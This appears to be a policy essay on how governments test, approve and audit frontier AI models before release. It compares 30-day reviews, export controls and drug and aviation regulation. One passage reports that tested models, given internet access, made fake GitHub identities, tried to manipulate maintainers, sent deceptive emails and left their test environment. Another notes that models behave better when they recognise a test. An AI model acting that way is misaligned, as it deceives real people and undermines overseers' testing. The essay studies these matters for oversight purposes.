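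Its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, shows how the institute measures hacking ability. The researchers first gave the model short, self-contained puzzles, each with a hidden code it could reach only by exploiting a flaw. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. They then had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which they estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model was the first to finish the whole attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

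Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete the task, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The simulated company also had no defenders watching for intruders, so the model might do considerably worse against a bank with a good security team.

The institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a round of tests in July, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models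 left the test environment.

The testers had deliberately given both models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Each choice makes sense on its own, because testing a model without internet access can't reveal everything an attacker could do with it, and safeguards hide what a model is able to do, but together they put people outside the test at risk. The institute is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. Any government that asks for versions with reduced safeguards needs both protections before the first test, and it should meet at least the containment standard it expects of developers.

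### What a 30-day review can establish

No government has published a timetable for a 30-day review, so the one below is an illustration. Suppose Heron's developer plans no early release to trusted partners and will put the model on sale on 15 January 2027. It hands Heron to the government on 16 December, which leaves 20 working days up to and including 14 January, allowing for Christmas and New Year.

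| Days | Work | What the testers can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install the model, check that the files are the right ones, repeat a few of the developer's tests | That they have the model the developer described | Whether the developer will change it before launch |
| 4–8 | Run automated tests on versions with and without safeguards | Roughly how Heron compares with earlier models | What it could do with better tools or more computing time |
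| 9–17 | Run long simulated attacks, many times each | That Heron can carry out a given attack, if it succeeds | Whether it can't, if it fails |
| 18–23 | Have specialists attack the safeguards and mark answers on weapons | That a way around the safeguards exists, if they find one | How many others exist, and whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory |
| 24–27 | Let the developer make repairs, then attack again | Whether the same trick still works | Whether the repair opened a new gap |
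| 28–30 | Write up the results and brief officials and the developer | What the testers found and how sure they are | How millions of users will behave |

The review is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. One successful attack shows that Heron can carry it out, but twenty failures might mean that Heron is harmless, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that they needed another week. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. Officials should therefore report a clean review as "we found no serious problem in 20 working days" and resist requests to shorten this to "safe".

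Rare failures are especially hard to find in a month. Suppose Heron does something seriously harmful, without being asked, in one of every 10,000 sessions. If the testers run 3,000 realistic sessions, they have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance, and a person or a program would have to check the output of each. If customers then run 10 million sessions a day, the failure will occur about 1,000 times on the first day.

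Some questions take longer to answer, no matter how many testers there are. To find out whether Heron helps amateurs make a pathogen, researchers would ideally recruit novices, give half of them the model, and watch both groups attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work. Such a trial can easily take months because cells and bacteria need time to grow. In a 30-day review, experts have to read the model's answers instead and estimate how much those answers would help a novice.

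The timetable also leaves little time for repairs. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the product on sale, but if testers find a serious problem on day 23, the developer has about a week to fix it. The developer can change a filter in that time, but probably can't retrain the model and repeat the tests before the launch date. The order does not require the company to delay the launch.

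Testing would work better if it started earlier. CAISI's agreements already allow for continuing research with developers, so its staff could prepare tools and test a half-trained Heron in the autumn, then spend most of the 30 days checking what had changed. Starting early would also spread out the work. If five companies each released a new generation every ten weeks, the government would have 26 reviews a year and, at 30 days each, about two running at any time.

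### Testing across borders

#### The request to bypass Britain

On 24 September 2026 Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Politico story and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

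Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

On 11 October, a few weeks after the policy became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). By then, the British government was preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

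The American argument has some force, because every extra body that holds a powerful hacking model is another place from which it could leak, and a government naturally wants its own hospitals and power stations repaired first. But UK AISI is one of the few organisations with long experience of testing these models, and its staff may find things that American testers miss. Testing in sequence also wastes time. If the British had to wait for a 30-day American review and the company then launched on schedule, they would get the model on the same day as everyone else.

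The two institutes had shown in 2025 that they could test together. With a close ally, the sensible default is to test at the same time, under equally strict security, and to share warnings about specific software flaws immediately so that both countries can fix them.

The episode also shows how fragile voluntary access is. Britain lost early access to an important model because of a request from another government, and had no law or contract strong enough to prevent that. A country that wants dependable access needs either a legal right to it, as the EU has for models on its market, or a written agreement with the US government.

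#### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Its staff can download the weights, run the models on their own computers and remove the safeguards. But they can start only once the weights are public, so the results can't influence the release.

CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, comparing them with American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

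That difference matters to a company choosing a customer service model, but less for severe risks, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Measuring what these models can do is more useful, because defenders learn how long they have. Suppose Heron can take over a corporate network in January and open-weight models are six months behind. Companies then have until about July to prepare. After that, anyone with suitable computers could use a model that can do the same, and no developer could cut them off. Since the American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, CAISI's tests after release may be the main source of such warnings.

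#### How aviation regulators share the work

An aircraft designed in France needs an American type certificate before an American airline can fly it, but the FAA doesn't repeat the whole certification. Under 14 CFR 21.29, it can rely on the exporting country's regulator to certify that the design meets American requirements, provided the two countries have an agreement. The FAA's agreement with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works in both directions. The importing regulator concentrates on unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ.

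Each regulator can still refuse to follow the other. EASA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 a day before the FAA did. When the FAA let the redesigned aircraft fly again in November 2020, EASA took another ten weeks to finish its own review.

Aviation regulators can do this because they have published, closely matched standards and decades of experience with each other's work. AI testers have begun to gain that experience but have no common standard. An American finding that Heron falls below the threshold means little to a British official who doesn't know where the threshold is. Close intelligence ties might let the two governments share the threshold privately, but that wouldn't help Japan or Brazil nearly as much.

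Relying on another country's test results should be easier for AI than for aircraft, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while two aircraft of the same type can differ in how they were built. If British testers show that a certain version of Heron can complete a 32-step attack, American officials can rely on that result without repeating the test, as long as they trust the method. They can't adopt the British judgement of risk so easily, because filters, customers and the state of the nation's computers vary between countries.

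Governments could start by accepting each other's capability tests while each still judges the risk for itself. If the NSA tested Heron's hacking ability and UK AISI tested its knowledge of weapons during the same 30 days, each agency would have about twice as long for its test as it would if it did both.

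## Deciding whether a model may be released

Executive Order 14409 leaves it to the developer to decide whether the findings of a pre-release review are bad enough to stop the launch. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two frontier models that were already in use, and their developer shut them down for all users worldwide.

### Four decision rules

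There are four basic ways to make the decision. They matter most when the evidence is incomplete, which for frontier models is nearly always.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is incomplete | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides after advice | Critics have to persuade the developer that the model is too dangerous | The developer can release it | CAISI's voluntary tests |
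| Release unless a regulator objects | The regulator has to find grounds to stop the release, usually by a deadline | The release goes ahead when time runs out | Starting a drug trial in the United States |
| Release only with approval | The developer has to show that the model is acceptable | The model stays off the market | Marketing approval for drugs, type certificates for aircraft |
| Staged release to limited users | Whoever wants wider access has to show that it is safe to widen | The model stays with its current users | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |

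Suppose that on day 30 of Heron's review, the testers have found one way around its cyber filter and haven't finished the biology tests. The developer says it has fixed the filter. If the developer makes the release decision, Heron goes on sale the next day as long as the company believes its fix works.

Heron probably goes on sale under the second rule too. A regulator normally can't object just because it hasn't finished its review, so an understaffed regulator ends up approving models by default. A law can reduce this problem by letting the regulator extend the deadline once or object when evidence is missing.

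If Heron needs approval, the developer cannot release it until the regulator agrees. The developer then has a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly, but the regulator has less reason to hurry.

With staged release, a few vetted security teams get Heron while the biology tests continue. This is often the best choice, but someone still has to use one of the other three rules to decide when to let more people in. Vetting users also reduces the risk of misuse much more than the risk that the model acts against its users' intentions.

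### What happened without a settled rule

Anthropic chose staged release for its first Mythos model in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the announcement set off the process that led to the June executive order.

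On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The two were the same model with much stronger filters on Fable, as were their 5.1 successors. Anthropic had already previewed the model for the government and worked with officials to reduce its risks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

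#### The export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no capability they couldn't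 already get from other models.

The administration blamed Anthropic's handling of the concerns, which a senior official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders had little information because the government had not disclosed the order itself (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

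Part of the problem was that nobody had an agreed scale for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
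- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government should test any draft against its own cases before adopting it. But even an imperfect scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable 5 became available again on 1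 July, after 19 days.

The legal basis for this was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner was unprecedented.

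Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

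#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had been previewing the model for officials for a month and had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but it had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected publicly, saying this kind of process should not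 "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

Both companies had shown their models to the government in advance. Anthropic launched its model and had to withdraw it, while OpenAI held its model back for less than two weeks. Any developer would conclude that it should ask for permission before launching.

### Was this licensing?

Critics from both left and right said the government had in effect created a licensing system. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress analysis that the president had taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. In his view, these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, says the order had really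 set up involuntary licensing from the start. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the Anthropic letter as the preclearance system that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process.

The Trump administration's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

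Krishnan was right that no such agency existed, and the executive order could not have created one. As Just Security points out, a mandatory permit system needs a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. But his description doesn't fit the government's actions three weeks earlier, when it required a licence, by that name, for two particular models. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the practical result in June was close to "release only with approval".

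The government's veto lacked everything that makes a licensing system tolerable to the companies under it. Neither company could look up the standard it had to meet, find out when it would get an answer, or use a routine appeals process. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. Legislators can therefore realistically choose only whether to set rules for the veto, which the government has already used without any.

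### How drug approval makes the decision

The FDA's approval process is the best-known example of a veto governed by rules. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examine whether a similar process would suit AI. They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product before taking the next step, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

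The two parts reinforce each other. A drug company that needs permission will run more tests than it otherwise would, and will run them the way the regulator wants. It will also try to keep a good reputation with the regulator, because most of its future profits depend on drugs that still need approval. AI developers would have the same reason to behave well, since they earn most from their newest models and have another one coming in a few months.

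#### A defined product and a defined use

An applicant asks the FDA to approve a particular molecule for a particular condition. Each of the three trial phases tests something narrower than whether the drug is safe, and failure in any phase can end the project before more people take the drug.

Because the use is defined, regulators can also weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. Doctors will accept a cancer drug that makes patients violently ill if it keeps them alive, but nobody would approve the same drug for headaches. Since 1962 companies have therefore had to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe.

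The AI Now Institute wants AI regulators to demand proof of benefit too. It argues that nobody can tell whether benefits outweigh harms without evidence of both, and that policymakers have concentrated on the harms. It acknowledges that this is hard because developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. Heron's developer, for example, might say that the model "helps people do their best work", which no trial could prove or refute.

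A narrower version would work better for frontier models. The developer should have to show a benefit only when it asks for permission to offer a dangerous ability, because customers can judge for themselves whether Heron is useful in general. If it wants to give hospital security teams a version of Heron that writes working attack code, it could run a trial in which only some teams use it, and count how many flaws each group repairs.

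#### Errors in both directions

A regulator with a veto can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve something harmful, as the FDA did in 1999 with the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It can also keep something useful from people who need it, as AIDS patients accused the FDA of doing in the late 1980s, when people were dying while promising drugs went through trials. A regulator tends to get more blame for the first kind of mistake, because the victims of a bad approval can often be identified, while the people an earlier approval would have saved usually can't.

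A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off for a model. Let *p* be the chance that Heron causes a disaster if it goes on sale now, *q* the chance that more testing would find the problem in time, *H* the cost of the disaster and *D* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and delaying release by a month for more tests would cost $100 million and have a 50% chance of catching the problem. The regulator should then wait if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the tests had only a 10% chance of catching the problem, it should wait only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. Weak tests are a reason for caution about a model, but they also make a delay less useful unless the developer spends the time on better safeguards.

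Nobody can tell whether Heron's chance of causing a disaster is 0.5% or 5%. If the release decision depends on that difference, the calculation can't settle it, and the decision has to follow whatever rule applies in cases of doubt.

The FDA reduces delay partly by accepting surrogate endpoints, early signs that stand in for the outcomes people care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival would take years. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine the agency now approves most or all new drugs this way, though researchers still debate the practice.

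Tests of dangerous abilities are surrogates as well. A regulator uses a model's score on a simulated attack to stand in for attacks on real companies. Drug regulators can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. AI regulators have very few real disasters to compare with the scores and hope to prevent more, so their surrogates will remain less certain.

Regulators can also approve a drug on condition that the company finishes some studies later, but companies often don't. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator loses much of its leverage once the product is on sale, so it should ask for the most important evidence before a model reaches the general public.

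### Where approval fits frontier AI and where it doesn't

Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that make drug approval possible and find that frontier AI meets some of them fairly well. A regulator needs to know who makes the products, and a handful of companies make nearly all the leading models. It also needs to notice when someone is developing a new one, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it, or a government watching the data centres, could detect a large training run. Carpenter and Ezell add that falling costs could weaken both advantages by letting many smaller laboratories enter the field.

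The fit is worse in four places.

The product keeps changing, so a regulator can't pool reports about a model as easily as reports from thousands of patients who all took the same drug.

Second, a model can do harm before anyone applies to release it, whereas a drug that fails its trials and is never sold endangers nobody. A thief could steal an unreleased model's weights. A veto over release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the model involved.

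Third, drug testers know what to look for. They have established measurements and statistics for liver damage, for example, and it happens often enough in trials for them to estimate how likely it is. AI testers face harms that they can name but can't assign a probability to, and perhaps others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to break a model's safeguards with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

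Fourth, a regulator must be able to check that the company ran the tests properly. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and large banks give regulators hundreds of figures every quarter, but nothing similar existed for AI developers.

The two authors think the most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk, but they don't say that approval could never work. The FDA started in 1906 with the power to act against drugs already on sale. In the 1930s it gained the power to review drugs before sale, and in 1962 the power to require proof of effectiveness. AI regulators could likewise begin with lighter rules and learn from them. The authors acknowledge that this plan has a weakness, since the most severe harms might happen while everyone is still learning.

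Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2024. Developers now have to tell the European Commission when a training run will pass its threshold, and they publish far more about their tests. Government testers have examined dozens of models. But the lack of reliable warning signs, which was half of the case against approval, is nearly as serious as it was then.

#### Copying aircraft certification instead

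An approval system closer to the FAA's could deal with some of these problems. The developer would need permission before starting a training run above a set size. To get it, the developer would have to describe its security and estimate what the model would be able to do. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements for that model and a test for each one. The developer would then run the tests. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may release the model and must safeguard it.

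This addresses the second problem well, because the regulator becomes involved before the model is capable of anything. It partly addresses the third, because both sides must say in advance what would count as a safe result. For Heron, the list might require that a skilled team fail to get working attack code past the filters in 200 hours. But the system depends on tests that measure the right things, and no list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer could also secretly use an uncertified model internally.

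#### Producing the missing evidence

The AI Now Institute argues instead that approval systems create knowledge as well as use it. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as AI is now. To get approval, companies had to do research and hand over large amounts of internal documentation, and the agency's own analyses sometimes contradicted theirs. A field of expertise grew up around this work. On this view, regulators shouldn't wait for a mature science of AI risk before requiring approval, because the requirement would help develop that science.

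History supports AI Now on the documents, but it is less clear that approval would produce good tests, because Carpenter and Ezell show that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics made partly outside the agency. AI Now also points out that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers have helped the FDA, sometimes by catching what it misses. Nobody who sells access to a frontier model has a duty to the people it might affect like the one doctors have to their patients.

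A regulator could use approval for the few dangers where testers already know roughly what to look for, such as known biological weapons and cyberattacks. Testers mostly don't yet know what to look for with loss of control, so for that danger a regulator should put more weight on containment and monitoring than on approval.

### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal system in June 2026, just before the government intervened. Both plans require outside evaluation, but they differ on who should be able to stop a release.

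OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes eventually requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

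In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the plan clause by clause and finds that without a veto, a "mandatory" evaluation is close to an "advisory" one. She accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be enough for most risks, but not for the worst ones, because a court case can't undo a biological attack. Her best criticism is that the deadline makes the system weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests replacing automatic permission at the deadline with an extension of limited length, which would be an easy improvement.

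Anthropic would let a government agency act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The independent evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as released, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

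The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. The first three grounds are the cleverest part of the plan because they make incomplete evidence itself a reason to act. A developer that gave its evaluator only two days with Heron would have broken the rules, whatever the evaluator found.

Anthropic also offers several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. It might have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be allowed to act only on the four grounds, not on its own judgement of the risk.

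That last limit goes too far. Suppose NSA testers, using secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work, conclude that Heron could shut down a power grid. If the developer's assessment and the independent evaluation both missed this, the agency could do nothing. A government body that knows more than the evaluator should be able to present its evidence to a judge, in private if necessary.

Under Anthropic's plan, a developer can release its model unless the agency finds a violation and acts on it, which may happen only after launch. The plan is therefore an example of "release unless a regulator objects". Khan and Anthropic's chief executive both compare it to aviation regulation, but an aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA before it can sell a new design. The plan is much closer to the European Commission's power to restrict models on sale.

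Supporters of true drug-style approval have included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who proposed it to Congress in 2023 for AI deployed on a large scale. It would give the public the most protection of the three, but it needs a regulator with enough staff and good enough tests to approve models promptly, and no country has one.

A sensible law could combine the rules. Most models would go on sale unless the regulator objected within a fixed period, which could be extended once. Anthropic's first three grounds would count as objections. A model that crossed a published threshold for weapons or cyberattack would start with vetted users, and its developer would need approval to release it more widely. On day 30, Heron would stay limited to its vetted users until the testers had finished the biology tests and tried to break the repaired filter.

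### Objections to a veto

#### Delay

Krishnan objects that approval would slow useful technology, and he is right that delay has drawbacks. An FDA-style review of 6 to 10 months would outlast several generations of models. Delay can also make people less safe. When Commerce restricted Mythos 5, it also cut off the partners who were using the model to repair their software, and they waited two weeks or more to get it back.

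The benefit of a delay also depends on what else attackers can use. If Anthropic's tests were right, holding back Fable 5 because of the Amazon bypass protected nobody, since older and cheaper models could do the same. Before stopping a release, a regulator should have to check whether attackers already have such alternatives. This objection to delay is much weaker when the review is short and covers only a few dangerous abilities, and the better testers keep their methods up to date, the shorter the review can be.

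Some people also worry that companies would move to countries with weaker rules. Europe once had easier drug standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that it moved towards the stricter American system rather than the reverse. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI models are easier to move across borders than factories.

#### Entrenched incumbents

A large company can pay for lawyers and withstand a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. Khan describes the evaluation and audit requirements in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" at the point where a small company tries to join the leaders. Whether the requirements protect incumbents would depend on where the threshold is and who pays, and the plan specifies neither.

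Approval also makes this worse because a regulator might come to prefer having few companies to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in industries with a small number of large firms, since a regulator can watch them all. Legislators can reduce the problem by setting the threshold for review according to what a model can do, so that most start-ups never reach it, and by having the government pay for a new company's first review. They can't remove it entirely, because a start-up that builds a model able to attack power grids should go through the same review as Google.

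#### Political misuse

The most serious objection is that a government could use a veto to reward its friends and punish its critics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval. It might first demand reasonable safety measures, then control over what a model may say about politics. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other party's.

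The June events gave people reason to worry. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which R Street Institute says it had never done to an American company. In June, Commerce imposed its export controls on Anthropic.

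There is no proof that the controls were a punishment. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also had to limit its launch within two weeks, and Conner himself accepts that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. But because the government published neither its criteria nor its order, it has no good way to show that it treated the two companies fairly.

The government acted without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't solve this. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn a decision. A halt could lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it, and the agency would have to publish its reasons, leaving out only what would help attackers. Under those terms, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, and its controls, which lasted 18 days,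 would not have reached the limit. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and everyone else could have judged whether the reason was good.

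## Choosing independent assessors and paying for them

Whoever decides on a model's release has to judge whether to believe the developer's evidence, and usually needs an outside assessor's help. Someone has to choose and pay that assessor. The developer has the money and controls access to the model, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavorable report.

The table compares four arrangements.

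| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Good, if the developer wants a demanding auditor | Severe, because the developer can hire someone else next year | Depends on the contract |
| A pooled fund pays the assessor | Needs a law or a separate agreement | The same few specialists, with steadier income | Milder, because no single developer can cut off the money | Good, if the fund's rules protect it |
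| An industry-funded body tests models under government supervision | Strong once developers must submit models, weak before that | Potentially the best, since it could pay industry salaries | The industry as a whole pays, and may sit on the board | The body decides, within the limits of official secrecy |
| Government examiners work inside the firm | The strongest, if a law backs it | Hard to recruit on government pay | No fees from the firm, but examiners may grow too friendly with it or want a job there | Varies: American nuclear inspectors publish their reports, and bank examiners don't |

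### Auditors the developer hires

Most American commitments so far leave the developer to hire its own auditor, because this needs no new institution. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must check compliance with the state's rules, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Because each company writes its own safety framework, passing the audit won't prove that its safeguards are good.

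On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent "auditor or evaluator" checks again, and an independent board committee hears from all of them. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

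The companies agreed dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the White House's wording:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

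Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor may see, whether each new model needs an audit, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards must exist, and because the standards are internal, each company may write its own. If Heron's developer had signed the commitments, it could meet the first deadline by hiring an accounting firm on December 31 that had never tested a model.

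#### The credit-rating comparison

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies funding their own evaluators to banks paying credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that created a mortgage security paid an agency to rate it, and could go to a rival if it expected a low grade. The agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of bad securities. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

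AI evaluators have the same incentive, and their position may be weaker. An AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible customers, so losing one would hurt it more than losing a customer hurt Moody's. Defaults also exposed the bad ratings within a few years, whereas an AI evaluator could badly underestimate the chance of a catastrophe and never find out.

But a developer keeps running its own model and suffers when the model misbehaves, whereas a bank could sell a bad security and leave investors with the loss. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it has some reason to want an evaluator who finds such faults first. This incentive is weakest for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as a biological attack.

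The rating agencies also made an honest mistake. Their calculations, like the regulators' stress tests, gave too little weight to the risk of a fall in house prices, and changing who paid the agencies would not have corrected that. AI evaluators could make the same kind of mistake if they all rely on the same flawed tests.

### Assessors on the manufacturer's payroll: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to make official findings on the agency's behalf, which goes further than letting the manufacturer hire auditors.

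The FAA used to appoint these engineers at Boeing individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

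#### How the software change escaped review

The delegated work came to include flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX's engines were larger than those on older 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. Boeing's first version worked only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed, needed two different kinds of sensor reading to switch on, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

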